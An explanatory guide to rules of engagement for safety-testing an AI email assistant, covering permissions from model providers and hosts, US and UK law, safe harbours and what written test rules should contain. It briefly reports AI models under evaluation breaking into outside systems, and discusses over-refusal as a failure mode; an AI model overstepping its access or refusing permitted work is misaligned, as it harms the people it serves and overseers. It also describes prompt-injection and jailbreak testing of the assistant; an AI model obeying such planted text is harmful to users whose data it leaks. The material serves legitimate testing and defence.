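# Rules of engagement for safety-testing an AI system: authorisation, synthetic data and withholding working exploits

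## What are rules of engagement, and why does an AI feature need its own?

Rules of engagement are the written permissions and limits that the parties to a security or safety test agree on before it begins. They matter most for red teaming, which tests a system by trying to make it fail, as an adversary would. Security teams were attacking their own networks this way long before language models existed, and companies now do the same to products that run on those models. A red team does things that its employer normally forbids and that a court might treat as crimes if a stranger did them. Someone with authority therefore has to decide in advance what the team may do, to which systems, and when it must stop.

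The usual reference is Special Publication 800-115 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), titled *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*. Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008) wrote it for federal agencies, but other organisations may use it. NIST's online glossary entry, *Rules of Engagement (ROE)*, gives a short definition that it credits to the guide. It defines the rules as detailed guidelines and constraints on a security test, which give the team "authority to conduct defined activities without the need for additional permissions".

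The guide describes the rules alongside the assessment plan, which covers the scope, who may carry out the test, the logistics, how the team handles sensitive data, and what happens if there is an incident. Scope means which systems, accounts, data and methods the test may involve and which it may not. Rules of engagement contain the same information but also authorise acts that the organisation's policies usually prohibit, such as an attack intended to compromise a system. This authorisation distinguishes a test from a real attack, since the actions may otherwise be identical. Scarfone and colleagues argue that a written plan protects both the organisation, which runs less risk of an accidental outage or disclosure, and the testers, who can show that management understood and agreed to what they did.

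A second reason to write the rules down is that they help people interpret the result. *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement*, an essay from The AI Research Center, starts with a red team that breaks a system in minutes, after which nobody can say what the break proves. The tested model may not have been the version the organisation planned to use, or the filters may have been off. If such details are unknown, the essay argues, a dramatic failure is an anecdote, and a clean run is more dangerous because people may take it for evidence of safety.

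The essay reports no experiment of its own, but studies of red teaming reach similar conclusions. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Michael Feffer and colleagues, 2024) found no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of AI red teaming. Published exercises differed in their threat model (the assumptions about who attacks and with what means), what they tested, the setting, and how the findings were used. A year later, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) still described the discipline as lacking a coherent theoretical foundation. Saying only that a product "has been red-teamed" therefore tells readers very little, so each test needs written rules that define what it involves.

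Rules may make a test less realistic than a real attack. Scarfone and colleagues acknowledge that assessors often work within time limits that attackers do not face. The essay proposes fixing the target, the authority, the safety boundary and the standard of evidence, while leaving the tester free to choose methods within those limits. This addresses the worry about scripted attacks, but a test that must stay away from live systems will still miss a flaw that exists only there.

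### The email assistant and its layers

Suppose a small firm has built an email assistant that reads a mailbox, looks up customer records and can send mail. The firm is the feature owner, meaning it builds and runs the product feature under test. It rents the language model from a model provider, the company that runs the model and sets the terms for its use. The assistant reaches the model through an API, a connection that lets one company's software call on another's. Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) describes the use of models from outside organisations as common. For tests, the firm keeps a staging copy, a separate running copy of the feature that is cut off from real users.

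| Layer | What it does | Who controls it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The firm's code and instructions | Assembles each request and gives the model its standing orders | The firm |
| The rented model | Reads the text, drafts replies, chooses when to use a tool | The model provider |
| The cloud host | Runs the firm's code on rented computers | The hosting company |
| The mailbox | Supplies the incoming mail | The firm holds the account, but outsiders write much of what arrives |
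| The customer records | Supply names, addresses and orders | The firm, though the data describe other people |
| The sending tool | Delivers mail | The firm, until a message reaches somebody else's server |

Prompt injection is one of the two kinds of attack that concern the firm most. An attacker places text in a model's input, often inside a document or email, to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. This works because the model receives both the firm's instructions and the attacker's as text, and has no reliable way to distinguish which carry authority.

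A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce output that its safety training or filters should have blocked. The user usually supplies it on purpose, whereas the victim of a prompt injection may only have received a message.

The system under test is the exact combination of model version, instructions, data sources, tools, permissions and filters, and only the feature owner has put that combination together. A provider that tests its model in isolation has not tested this firm's instructions, mailbox or sending tool. A small firm may still be tempted to leave this work to the provider. Kennedy and colleagues write that application developers may be unable or unwilling to run a serious red-teaming programme, and trust that the models they have built upon are safe enough.

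### Where the rules for ordinary software fall short

NIST's guide predates the whole technology, and most of its structure carries over. Four things about an AI feature strain it.

A language model can respond differently to the same input because it typically picks each next piece of text by a weighted random draw. The same email can produce a leak on one run and a harmless summary on another, whereas an ordinary program given the same input in the same state mostly does the same thing again. Scarfone and colleagues tell testers that they can verify a repair only by performing an exact copy of the original test. One such repeat is nearly conclusive for a misconfigured firewall but shows little about the assistant. If an attack works on 2% of tries, a single repeat will miss it 98% of the time even if nothing has been repaired. The chance of seeing it at least once in n independent tries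 is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is only about 64% after 50 tries. If all 50 tries are clean, that rules out, at 95% confidence, only success rates above about 6%. The rules therefore have to set the number of tries and define a success before anyone sees a result.

Testers also add variation. Faculty's *Beyond manual red teaming* notes that two experts who start from the same question can diverge quickly, which makes it hard to compare models. Faculty has an interest in making this point because it is promoting an automated system, but the problem will be familiar to anyone who has used a chatbot more than once.

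The tester also owns only part of the system. Scarfone and colleagues write that when some of an organisation's machines sit on a third party's network, the network's owner usually must also consent to security testing in writing. This was a special case in 2008, but it is normal for a feature built on a rented model, and the assistant depends on at least two outside companies. Outside ownership also makes test results harder to interpret. Scarfone and colleagues warn that a firewall along the route may block test traffic and so hide a weakness, and that testers on someone else's network may not know about such controls or be able to change them. A provider's filters can have the same effect. If an attack on the assistant fails, the firm may be unable to tell whether its own defences stopped it or a filter that the provider could change next month.

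Exploits against language models can also be easier to reuse. An attack on conventional software often consists of code for a particular version and takes some skill to use. An attack on a language model may be a paragraph of plain English that any reader can paste, perhaps into another product that uses the same model. The 2008 guide already treats information about vulnerabilities as confidential, but a description of a network flaw usually leaves the reader some work to do before they can exploit it. An accurate transcript of a successful prompt injection may leave none, so the test report itself needs to be protected.

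The last difference is that a model with tools can itself act outside the test. In the kind of test that Scarfone and colleagues had in mind, people attack machines, and the plan lists the network addresses the testers will use so that administrators can tell a test from a real intrusion. But an email that the assistant sends during a test comes from the firm's own sending tool and looks like any other email from the firm. If it reaches a real customer, the test has affected somebody who never agreed to it, even though the human tester typed only permitted inputs. The risk is practical, since OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that models under evaluation had broken into outside systems. Rules for testing the assistant therefore have to limit what it can reach as well as what the tester may do.

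### Red teaming, measurement and field trials

Red teaming can find a failure, but it is the wrong instrument for measuring how often that failure will happen. A pilot of NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme shows why. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025), published that November (NIST, 2025), reports that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. Each application had one or more of three jobs: discussing television series without giving away the plot, planning meals around a diet, or planning a journey.

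NIST tested the applications in three ways. Model testing ran a fixed set of prompts through each application to examine its capabilities, red teamers tried to make it break its guardrails, and field testers used it as they might in ordinary life. In the television task, field testers had to learn about a series without meeting spoilers, while red teamers tried to extract the spoilers, which stood in for private, proprietary or dangerous information. A guardrail in the pilot covered what the application should share as well as what it should withhold, so an application could also fail by withholding something harmless. The email assistant can fail in the same way, by refusing to tell a clerk when an order left the warehouse. This kind of failure involves no intruder, so a security team writing the rules alone might not think to include it.

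Fifty-one red teamers took part in NIST's ARIA programme between December 2024 and January 2025, according to *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement*, which takes the figure from NIST's report. The 457 people Kennedy and colleagues mention are a separate count, of those who enrolled in a public exercise alongside ARIA that autumn. NIST's *ARIA Orientation Slides Red Teamers* asked whether anyone could induce the application to produce a violation. Afterwards, a questionnaire asked each red teamer how many attacks they had tried and how many had succeeded. Dividing successes by attempts gives a success rate, but only for people who were told to break the application, chose their own attacks and decided when to give up. NIST's *AI Evaluations* (2024), an overview of the programme, states that red teaming gives no direct insight into whether a failure occurs in regular use. Field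 testing can show whether people encounter the failure, how often, and which people do.

The pilot's example scores bear this out. NIST combined its evidence on each application into an index from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk. These are the scores for validity and reliability:

| Kind of test | Application A, travel | Application B, television | Application C, meals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
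| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

Scores can be compared only within a column, because NIST warns that comparisons between applications are meaningless here. The television application scored worse with ordinary users than with people attacking it, and the meal planner did worst on the fixed prompts. Three examples are too few to establish a general rule, and the rows rest on somewhat different evidence, since the red-teaming and field scores include the testers' own questionnaire answers while the model-testing scores come from annotators alone. Still, nobody could have predicted the bottom row from the middle one.

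Annotators also had trouble deciding whether a failure had occurred. In the judgements that NIST labels non-calibrated, they answered yes 185 times, no 445 times, and "unable to determine" 111 times. If trained annotators cannot always tell whether an application has given away a television plot, a firm should not expect its testers to agree on what counts as an improper disclosure of customer data unless the rules define it. NIST has continued with the approach and lists a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations dated 18 September 2026.

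Suppose a tester gets the email assistant to reveal another customer's address once in forty tries. This shows that the leak is reachable in that version with those settings, but not that one customer in forty will see a stranger's address. The rate in ordinary use may be close to zero. How much that rate matters depends on the failure. Somebody who wants the address will try forty times, so for this kind of leak, reachability is most of what the firm needs to know. Nobody is trying to provoke a wrong delivery date, so the seriousness of that problem depends on how often it happens, and the firm needs a field trial to find out. If all forty tries for the address had failed, the firm would have learned only that this tester did not get through by this route.

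## Whose permission is needed when you own the feature but not the model?

A tester who tries forty times to get a stranger's address out of the email assistant sends forty requests through other companies' computers. The firm can permit the part of the test that runs in its own code, but whoever controls each of the other systems must consent to the rest.

| Layer | Who can permit a test | What that permission leaves out | What may happen without it |
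| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The firm's code, instructions and staging copy | A manager with authority over the system | Everything the firm rents | Discipline for an employee, a criminal complaint against an outsider |
| The rented model | The model provider, in its terms or by written approval | The firm's data and tools | Blocked requests, a suspended account, a claim for breach of contract |
| The rented computers | The cloud host, usually in a published policy | A model that another company runs | Suspended hosting, or a claim if other customers suffer |
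| Connected services, such as the mail host and the customer database | The company that runs each service | Servers elsewhere that receive the mail | A suspended account and, if the test breaks into the service, prosecution |
| Mailboxes and customer records | The firm for the account, and for some uses the people described | Other people in the same mailbox | Complaints, a regulator's investigation, claims for damages |

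A test needs permission from whoever controls each layer it passes through. An attack on the staging copy with an invented mailbox may need permission from only the firm, the provider and the host. The same attack on the live product could need permission from all five parties.

### What the firm can permit on its own

The firm can authorise attacks on the code it wrote, the instructions it gives the model and the staging copy. The approval must come from somebody with authority over the system. A developer who invites a friend to attack the assistant has not given valid permission unless the developer's job includes deciding who may access the system. An employee who tests without approval will probably face a disciplinary hearing at worst, but an outside contractor risks a criminal complaint.

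Authorising the use of the mailbox and the customer records is harder, because they concern people who do not know about the test. The firm cannot consent on their behalf, and data-protection law may forbid using their details in a test even if managers have approved it.

A written authorisation can still help if a tester sees real data by accident. *Safe Harbor*, a guidance page from HackerOne, a company that connects organisations with outside hackers who look for flaws, says that many privacy laws distinguish authorised from unauthorised activity. It says a clear statement of permission may therefore help to show that a test was not a data breach that the firm must report, although what counts as a reportable breach is uncertain under some of these laws. Testing on a mailbox that contains no real people's data avoids this uncertainty.

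### What model providers allow

Providers restrict testing through two documents. A usage policy lists what customers may and may not do with the model. The terms of service make that policy part of a contract, so if a customer breaks the policy, the provider can close the account or go to court.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, compared the policies of seven AI companies that March. They found that the terms of most popular systems prohibited much of what a red team does, including jailbreaks and other ways round safety guardrails. The three providers that a small firm would most likely rent from differed in the details:

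| Provider, March 2024 | Words that bear on testing | Did it give users reasons for enforcement? | Was there an appeal? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | A safe harbour for "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Usage policy disallowed "adversarial testing"; the company kept "final and sole discretion" over who had acted in good faith | No | None found |
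| Google | Terms prohibited getting round safety guardrails | Yes, in some form | None found |

OpenAI added its wording on model research after reading a draft of the paper, but Longpre and colleagues still thought the scope was ambiguous. A firm testing its own product is not doing academic research, so it would have had to rely on the first phrase.

Providers have different rules on bypassing safeguards and change them often. OpenAI's usage policies of January 2024 prohibited it unless OpenAI supported the work, and gave red teaming as an example. The policy that Anthropic brought into force in June 2024 barred jailbreaking and prompt injection aimed at harmful output unless Anthropic had approved the use. Google's prohibited-use policy of December 2024 banned bypassing safety filters, but let Google make exceptions on grounds that included science and education. All three policies left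 some way to get permission, but none gave customers a general right to attack. These policies may have changed since. The firm is bound by the version in force on the day of the test and should save a dated copy of it.

Such clauses may not cover everything the firm wants to do. Suppose a tester plants an email designed to make the assistant forward an invented customer's address. The output would be an ordinary email containing a made-up street name, so a ban on producing harmful output, read narrowly, might not apply, but a ban on getting round safeguards might. If the tester instead tries to make the assistant write instructions for a weapon, every version of the clause applies. A firm that relies on its own narrow reading puts its account at risk, so it is safer to describe the test to the provider and ask whether it is allowed.

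Losing the account could hurt the firm more than a lawsuit would. Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers whose accounts OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during work they considered to be in the public interest. They withhold most of the details to protect the people involved, so outsiders cannot check how typical the cases were. They say that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. The one case they describe in full concerns an artist who was investigating whether Midjourney's image generator copied existing work. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. He lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and the company's blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it difficult to open another account.

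A researcher whose account is suspended may lose a project, but a firm that tests through the account serving its customers would have its product taken offline. A separate testing account reduces this risk only if the provider knows what it is for, since a provider that can ban a credit card can probably tell that two accounts have the same owner.

It should be clearer where to send the question. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* gives an address that people should write to before proceeding if they are unsure whether their research fits its guidelines. But the policy is for people who report flaws to Anthropic, and it offers little guidance to customers who want to attack their own products. It also requires researchers to comply with "all applicable federal, state, and local laws" without settling whether a particular test is lawful.

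The firm could bypass the provider by rehearsing its attacks on a model whose weights anyone can download. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers liked Meta's Llama models because a model running on the tester's own machine has no account to suspend. A firm that rehearsed on Llama would be testing a different system, though, and an attack that fails there may well succeed on the model it rents. The tester would also still be bound by the downloaded model's licence. Meta's licence for Llama 2, for example, ended the user's access if the user relied on the model's outputs in intellectual-property litigation.

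### The cloud host and connected services

Cloud hosts have dealt with security testers for longer than model providers have, and their rules are more settled. Amazon Web Services, for example, lets customers test their own resources on a published list of its services without asking first. It prohibits attacks meant to overwhelm a service with traffic, except under a separate procedure, because many customers share the same equipment and the others have not agreed to an outage. For the email assistant, the permission to test covers the rented computers and the firm's code on them, but not a model that those computers call over the internet, even if the firm pays for both on one invoice.

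The mail host and the supplier of the customer database have their own terms, and what the firm may test under them depends on what the attack does. If a planted email makes the assistant request a thousand customer records in a minute, the supplier sees a burst of queries from a valid account. The burst may exceed a usage limit and get the account suspended, but every record belongs to the firm. If the attack instead exploits a flaw in the supplier's software and returns another company's customer records, the firm's consent and the tester's good intentions are not enough without the supplier's prior agreement. A tester could move from the first case to the second without noticing, because both begin with text sent to the same assistant.

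The firm cannot get consent from every person and company that a test email might reach, so test emails can go only to addresses the firm controls.

### What unauthorised-access law asks

Testing without permission, even if somebody asked and got no answer, may be a breach of contract or a crime. In the US the main statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. It applies to people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have, and it allows both prosecution and private lawsuits. For years American courts disagreed about whether the Act covered people who used a valid login for a purpose the owner had forbidden.

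The Supreme Court settled most of that disagreement in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had searched a law-enforcement database for a number plate in return for money. His department's rules forbade this, but his login gave him access to the record. The Court ruled six to three that he had not violated the Act. It held that people exceed their authorised access when they take information from files, folders, databases or other parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they misuse information they are entitled to access. The majority compared the question to whether a gate is up or down. In a footnote, it left open whether a contract can close the gate or only a technical barrier can.

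That footnote leaves a tester of language models in doubt. The firm pays for an API key, so the provider has given it access. A clause that forbids jailbreaking looks like a rule about how the firm may use that access, and on that view *Van Buren* favours the tester. The provider could answer that its safety filter is a technical barrier and that the tester bypassed it. But the filter doesn't protect a stored record, since the model composes its reply only when someone asks. Prompt injection fits the statute more easily. If an outsider's email makes the assistant fetch a stranger's record, the outsider has obtained a stored record that was closed to them, even though the assistant was entitled to read it.

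Longpre and colleagues thought in 2024 that AI developers could use the Act to sue researchers who accessed models in unintended ways, though they acknowledged that the legal analysis of such attacks is complicated. They cite a similar argument from OpenAI. When it tried to get the New York Times's copyright lawsuit dismissed, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. This was an allegation rather than a ruling, but it shows that a provider may describe probing as an attack when the results are unwelcome.

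In 2022 the Justice Department adopted a policy that "good-faith security research should not be charged" under the Act. Researchers qualify if they access a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw, take care to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to improve security or safety. The policy guides federal prosecutors, but it does not bind state prosecutors or prevent a private lawsuit, and a later administration can withdraw it.

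The definition also refers to a "security flaw or vulnerability", which fits some tests of the assistant better than others. Leaking a customer's address is clearly a security flaw, but it is much less clear that the policy protects someone who tries to make the assistant insult customers or give them dangerous medical advice. Longpre and colleagues propose extending the department's definition to cover any behaviour that a usage policy disallows, and call this wider activity safety research. The department has not promised to follow their proposal.

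Copyright law is another source of risk in the US. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions, and security researchers already have one. A petition filed in 2023 asked for another, to let researchers investigate bias in generative AI. The Librarian refused it in October 2024 on the advice of the Copyright Office, which was not persuaded that section 1201 was blocking the researchers. The obstacles they described, such as suspended accounts and restrictive terms, came mostly from the companies' control over their own services.

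The refusal therefore left open whether red teaming breaks copyright law, and the exemptions do not come up for general renewal until 2027. HackerOne still lists recommendations for an AI exemption among the sources for its 2026 guidance. This uncertainty may matter more to a business than to a university, because the DMCA's criminal penalties apply to people who act wilfully and for commercial advantage or private gain. A paid tester working on a commercial product comes closer to fitting that description than an academic does.

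In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 defines whose permission counts. It is an offence under the Act to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. Access is unauthorised when the person is not entitled to control access of that kind and has no consent from somebody who is. A tester with a letter from the email firm therefore has consent only for the firm's systems. A separate offence covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer, whether intentionally or recklessly.

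The words "of that kind" make the British test stricter in one respect. In a case that reached the House of Lords in 1999, an American Express employee was allowed to view certain customer accounts but opened others. The Lords held that her authority to view some data did not extend to similar data. A provider might similarly argue that it consented to ordinary use of its model but not to jailbreaking. The 1990 Act predates the technology and does not settle whether that argument works.

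The access offence requires the tester to know that the access is unauthorised, so a contractor who honestly believes that the firm has cleared the test with its provider may not be guilty of it. A contractor who has read the provider's terms and carried on anyway will find it harder to claim that belief. The 1990 Act has no defence for good-faith research. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said that the government was looking at adding one, but defendants cannot rely on it until it becomes law.

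A firm that wants a lawyer's opinion on any of this should get it before the test. TechTarget's *What to know about red team testing and the law* reports that the attorney David Patariu, speaking at the RSAC 2026 security conference, warned against bringing lawyers in afterwards. A company may hope to keep its test records out of a lawsuit by claiming they were part of confidential legal advice. Patariu said the claim will fail in court if the engineers ran the test first, and will look like an attempt to hide the documents.

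### Safe harbours for invited outsiders

A contract covers testers the firm has hired. Outsiders also look for flaws, and many system owners encourage them with a safe harbour, a promise not to pursue people who test in good faith within stated rules. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that AI companies' existing promises mostly covered traditional security problems, such as getting into someone else's account, and usually didn't protect someone who showed that a model would write hate speech. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre add in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that companies discourage such work by implicitly threatening to ban the people who do it.

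Longpre and colleagues propose a two-part promise. In the legal part, a company would agree not to sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure policy. It would treat the research as authorised under the CFAA, make no claim under the DMCA, and waive any terms of use that forbid it. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was in good faith. In return, the researcher would test only the systems in scope, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. A researcher who came across other people's data would have to stop, report it at once and delete all copies.

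The technical half deals with account suspensions, which a promise not to sue doesn't prevent. A company could let independent bodies such as universities approve researchers in advance. Each body would have its own API keys, so the company could trace any misuse to the institution that vouched for the user. Meta already gives researchers access to social media data through the University of Michigan in roughly this way. A company unwilling to share that decision could instead offer a transparent appeal after a suspension, preferably with outside reviewers, and reinstate people who had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues admit that advance approval could fail if companies accepted only a few partners or left out the more critical ones.

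A provider might worry that criminals will call themselves researchers, but under the proposal protection depends on what people did, not on who they say they are. Someone who stole data or published a dangerous exploit early would have broken the conditions and could not claim the promise afterwards. This works well enough for lawsuits, which come after the event, but less well for suspensions. A provider that sees a stream of jailbreaks has to decide within minutes whether to cut the account off, when a careful researcher and a criminal may look the same. That is presumably why the technical half needs either advance approval or an appeal.

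Researchers have the opposite worry, that the company decides who was acting in good faith. Meta and Anthropic both reserved that decision for themselves in 2024. A promise on those terms does little to reassure researchers whose findings embarrass the company, who need it most. Longpre and colleagues consider this the most important point to change, and want researchers to be able to justify their conduct in court. HackerOne's guidance also says that good faith "should not be unilaterally determined by an organization". It says that if the two sides cannot agree, they should look to common practice among security researchers, and that the organisation may not withdraw the protection retroactively.

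The reply is right in principle but says little about procedure. HackerOne doesn't name an arbitrator, and AI safety research has hardly any common practice yet. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers disagreed about whether to warn a company before publishing, and even about which kinds of red teaming were acceptable. A written promise would still be better than none, because a company that sued despite it would have to explain to a judge why its own authorisation did not count.

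On 20 January 2026 HackerOne (2026) announced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. Ilona Cohen, its chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the framework builds on the Justice Department's policy and on the company's earlier safe harbour for ordinary software. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*, organisations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and not to take legal action over it. They also agree to grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service and to support researchers against claims by third parties. The framework covers attempts to get round a model's safety measures and to provoke unintended output, both of which older promises tended to omit. HackerOne sells the programmes in which customers use the framework, so its claim that safe harbour is a "baseline requirement"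 is partly marketing.

The framework applies only to AI systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls, which is a serious limit for the email firm. The firm can adopt it and promise not to sue a stranger who attacks its assistant, but it cannot promise that its model provider will do the same. The stranger's jailbreaks reach the provider through the firm's API key, so the firm's own account is most at risk, and the provider could mistake the activity of hundreds of invited hackers for a takeover of the firm's product. Adopting the framework also does not widen a programme's scope, so any connected service that was out of bounds remains so. The firm should clear the programme with its provider before opening it, and tell participants plainly which layers its promise does not cover.

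Providers could close most of this gap by making the same promise themselves. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators.

### Tests that no owner can permit

Some tests remain illegal even if every company in the chain agrees to them. Child sexual abuse material is the main example. A firm might reasonably want to check whether its product can produce such material by asking for some, but a successful test creates the material, which is a crime in the UK whoever owns the system. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* confirms that creating, possessing or distributing these images is already illegal when AI makes them. Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* traces the rule to 1994, when Parliament extended the law on indecent photographs of children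 to "pseudo-photographs", meaning images that appear to be photographs, however they were made.

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove criminal imagery from the internet, explains in *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) that testers checking a product's safety could commit an offence if they inadvertently created such imagery. The Home Office minister Lord Hanson wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they tested for this material. Developers could not tell when their safeguards failed or whether a repair had worked.

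Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which came into force on 29 June 2026, does not itself create a defence, but it allows the Secretary of State to make regulations that create one for people authorised by the Secretary of State to test technology. The regulations may attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees for it and provide for its withdrawal. According to the government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), they are subject to the draft affirmative procedure, so both Houses of Parliament must approve them before they take effect. There seem to be no such regulations as of early October 2026, so a tester should assume that there is no defence until the regulations exist and the tester holds an authorisation under them.

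The government's press release *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* mentions AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible authorised testers. A small firm with an email product is unlikely to be authorised, and much less likely than its model provider.

The same Act creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool designed to produce child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence was not yet in force in England and Wales in late August 2026, because most of the Act's provisions take effect only on a date chosen by the Secretary of State. The factsheet says the offence is aimed at people who optimise models for this purpose and will not criminalise AI developers. Once in force, it could still apply to a tester who retrained a model to see how easily its safeguards could be removed, unless the new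 defence was available by then.

The list of offences that the future defence may cover suggests that this also concerns firms whose products write only text. Besides images of children, it includes extreme pornography, sharing intimate pictures without consent, publishing obscene articles and possessing written guidance on how to abuse children sexually. Hanson's letter explains that the government widened the power partly so that authorised testers could check whether a model gives advice on grooming. An assistant that composes email could produce that kind of guidance, and a tester who saved the transcript might then possess an illegal document. The prompt itself may be an offence, even if the model refuses, because the list includes requesting the creation of a fake intimate image of an adult.

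The US has no general exception either. Longpre and colleagues warn that knowingly asking a model for certain content can be illegal in some jurisdictions, even for red teaming, particularly with systems that generate images or video. A company's safe harbour can waive only the company's own claims. Longpre and colleagues therefore ask governments to protect responsible testing of illegal content, and say these protections may need to be in statute before testers can rely on them.

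For the email assistant, this means leaving the whole category out of the test, including mild versions and one-off attempts. The firm can ask the provider what testing it has done and under what authority, and check that the provider's filters for this material are switched on. If the assistant produces such material unprompted, the tester should stop, forward nothing to colleagues and get legal advice at once about reporting it. The tester should also make no copies, because even taking a screenshot as evidence could be an offence.

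## What should the written rules say?

Once the firm has the permissions it needs, it has to turn them into written rules that testers can follow during a test. Feffer and colleagues found that published red-teaming exercises vary too widely to serve as a model, but their 2024 paper also proposed questions for a team to settle before, during and after a test. According to *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement*, these questions cover the version tested, its guardrails, the criteria for success, the testers' access and who is accountable afterwards. A usable set of rules answers them and adds some items from network security, such as emergency contacts and signatures.

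### The decision and the system

The document should open with the decision the test will inform and the name of the person who will make it. According to the essay, even a compelling report may have no effect without a named owner, because nobody is responsible for acting on it. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, gives similar advice. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* puts setting objectives and scope before designing any attack.

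If the email firm is deciding whether its assistant may send mail without a clerk's approval, the test has to cover messages that nobody asked for. These would matter much less if the assistant only wrote drafts. The firm should also write down in advance which results would change its decision. Otherwise, a manager with a launch date to meet could find a reason to call almost any leak minor.

According to the essay, the document should specify the model version as well as the product name, along with the date of access, the standing instructions, filters, tools, data sources, memory, the user's role, the language and the sampling settings, which control how randomly the model picks its words. If the provider won't disclose one of these, the document should record the gap as a limitation.

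Without this clause, the firm may test one system and launch another. Scarfone and colleagues describe administrators who tighten a system's settings before a test and put them back afterwards. AI testers can cause the opposite problem by having defences relaxed. The Japan AI Safety Institute advises them to ask for temporary changes to monitoring where necessary, and to request afterwards that the firm restore any defences it relaxed. If a tester breaks the assistant while a filter is off, the result applies to the assistant without that filter, which may not be the version customers will use.

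A separate rule should state whether testers wipe the assistant's memory between attempts. Some assistants keep notes between conversations, so a successful attack may leave text behind that affects every later attempt. The rules should also cover what happens if the provider updates the model during testing, since results from two versions can't be treated as results from one.

### Scope, methods and limits

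Scarfone and colleagues call it crucial to list the systems that testers may not touch as well as those they may. Without that list, an eager tester will assume that anything not mentioned is allowed, and a cautious one will leave out things the firm wanted tested. According to the essay, testers shouldn't have to guess whether they may use production services, submit personal information, reach third-party tools, create accounts, change permissions, keep outputs or exceed normal rate limits. For the assistant, the list has to cover tools as well as network addresses, because the model chooses during the test which tool to call.

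The clause on methods should specify how far to take an attack. The Japan AI Safety Institute distinguishes between showing that an attack might succeed, gathering evidence that it probably would, and confirming that it does. If the firm doesn't choose one of these, one tester may stop when the assistant drafts a forbidden email while another lets it send the email. They will then report different results for the same flaw, and the second will have taken a risk the firm never considered.

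Testers also leave files behind. The template in NIST's guide has a place to state whether testers may create or change files, and what they must do with those files afterwards. In a test of an email product, the files are mostly planted messages. A message left in the staging mailbox can trigger the same attack weeks later, when nobody remembers where it came from.

Testers' use of AI tools is a newer problem. CREST, an international non-profit that accredits cybersecurity companies, found that 69% of firms offering penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system) use AI, according to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*. A tester who pastes a test transcript into an outside chatbot discloses the tested firm's weaknesses to another company. The Japan AI Safety Institute suggests that contracts with outside testers prohibit subcontracting. The rules should apply the same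 caution to AI tools by naming the ones testers may use.

Test dates in the document help staff tell the test from a real attack, for example when an administrator finds a suspicious email in the logs three weeks later. Scarfone and colleagues suggest testing a live site in the evening to avoid disrupting its users. Office hours are usually better for a staging copy, which has no users to disrupt, because the people who can stop the test are at work.

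Rate limits protect the provider and the firm's account. A provider may cap queries in its licence, and the Japan AI Safety Institute warns against flooding a commercial service or sending it single requests that need unusually heavy processing. The rules should also set the number of attempts. Otherwise one tester may continue until an attempt succeeds while another stops after five, and a reader who sees only "succeeded" and "failed" will misread both results.

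### What counts as a failure

Testers need criteria they can apply to a transcript. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) describe the rules they use at Scale AI, a company that sells this kind of testing. They point out that words such as "concerning" and "unsafe" are conclusions, and that without a scoring framework, two reviewers can read the same conversation and disagree about whether it shows a problem.

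The graders first judge what the user asked for, before reading the model's reply, so that the reply can't affect their view of the request. They then judge how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm, by asking what the user would still have to supply. The two scores together determine how serious the finding is. Working code for finding weaknesses is a medium finding if the user asked to check their own program, and a critical one if the user named a target.

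Oathout and colleagues designed this for people who ask a model for help with hacking, so it needs some adapting for prompt injection, where the malicious request does not come from the person using the assistant. Two of their practices carry over. They score a conversation as a whole, because attackers split a job into pieces that each look harmless. For example, an assistant that gives out a street in one reply and the house number in the next has disclosed an address. They also count a model's refusal of a legitimate request as a failure.

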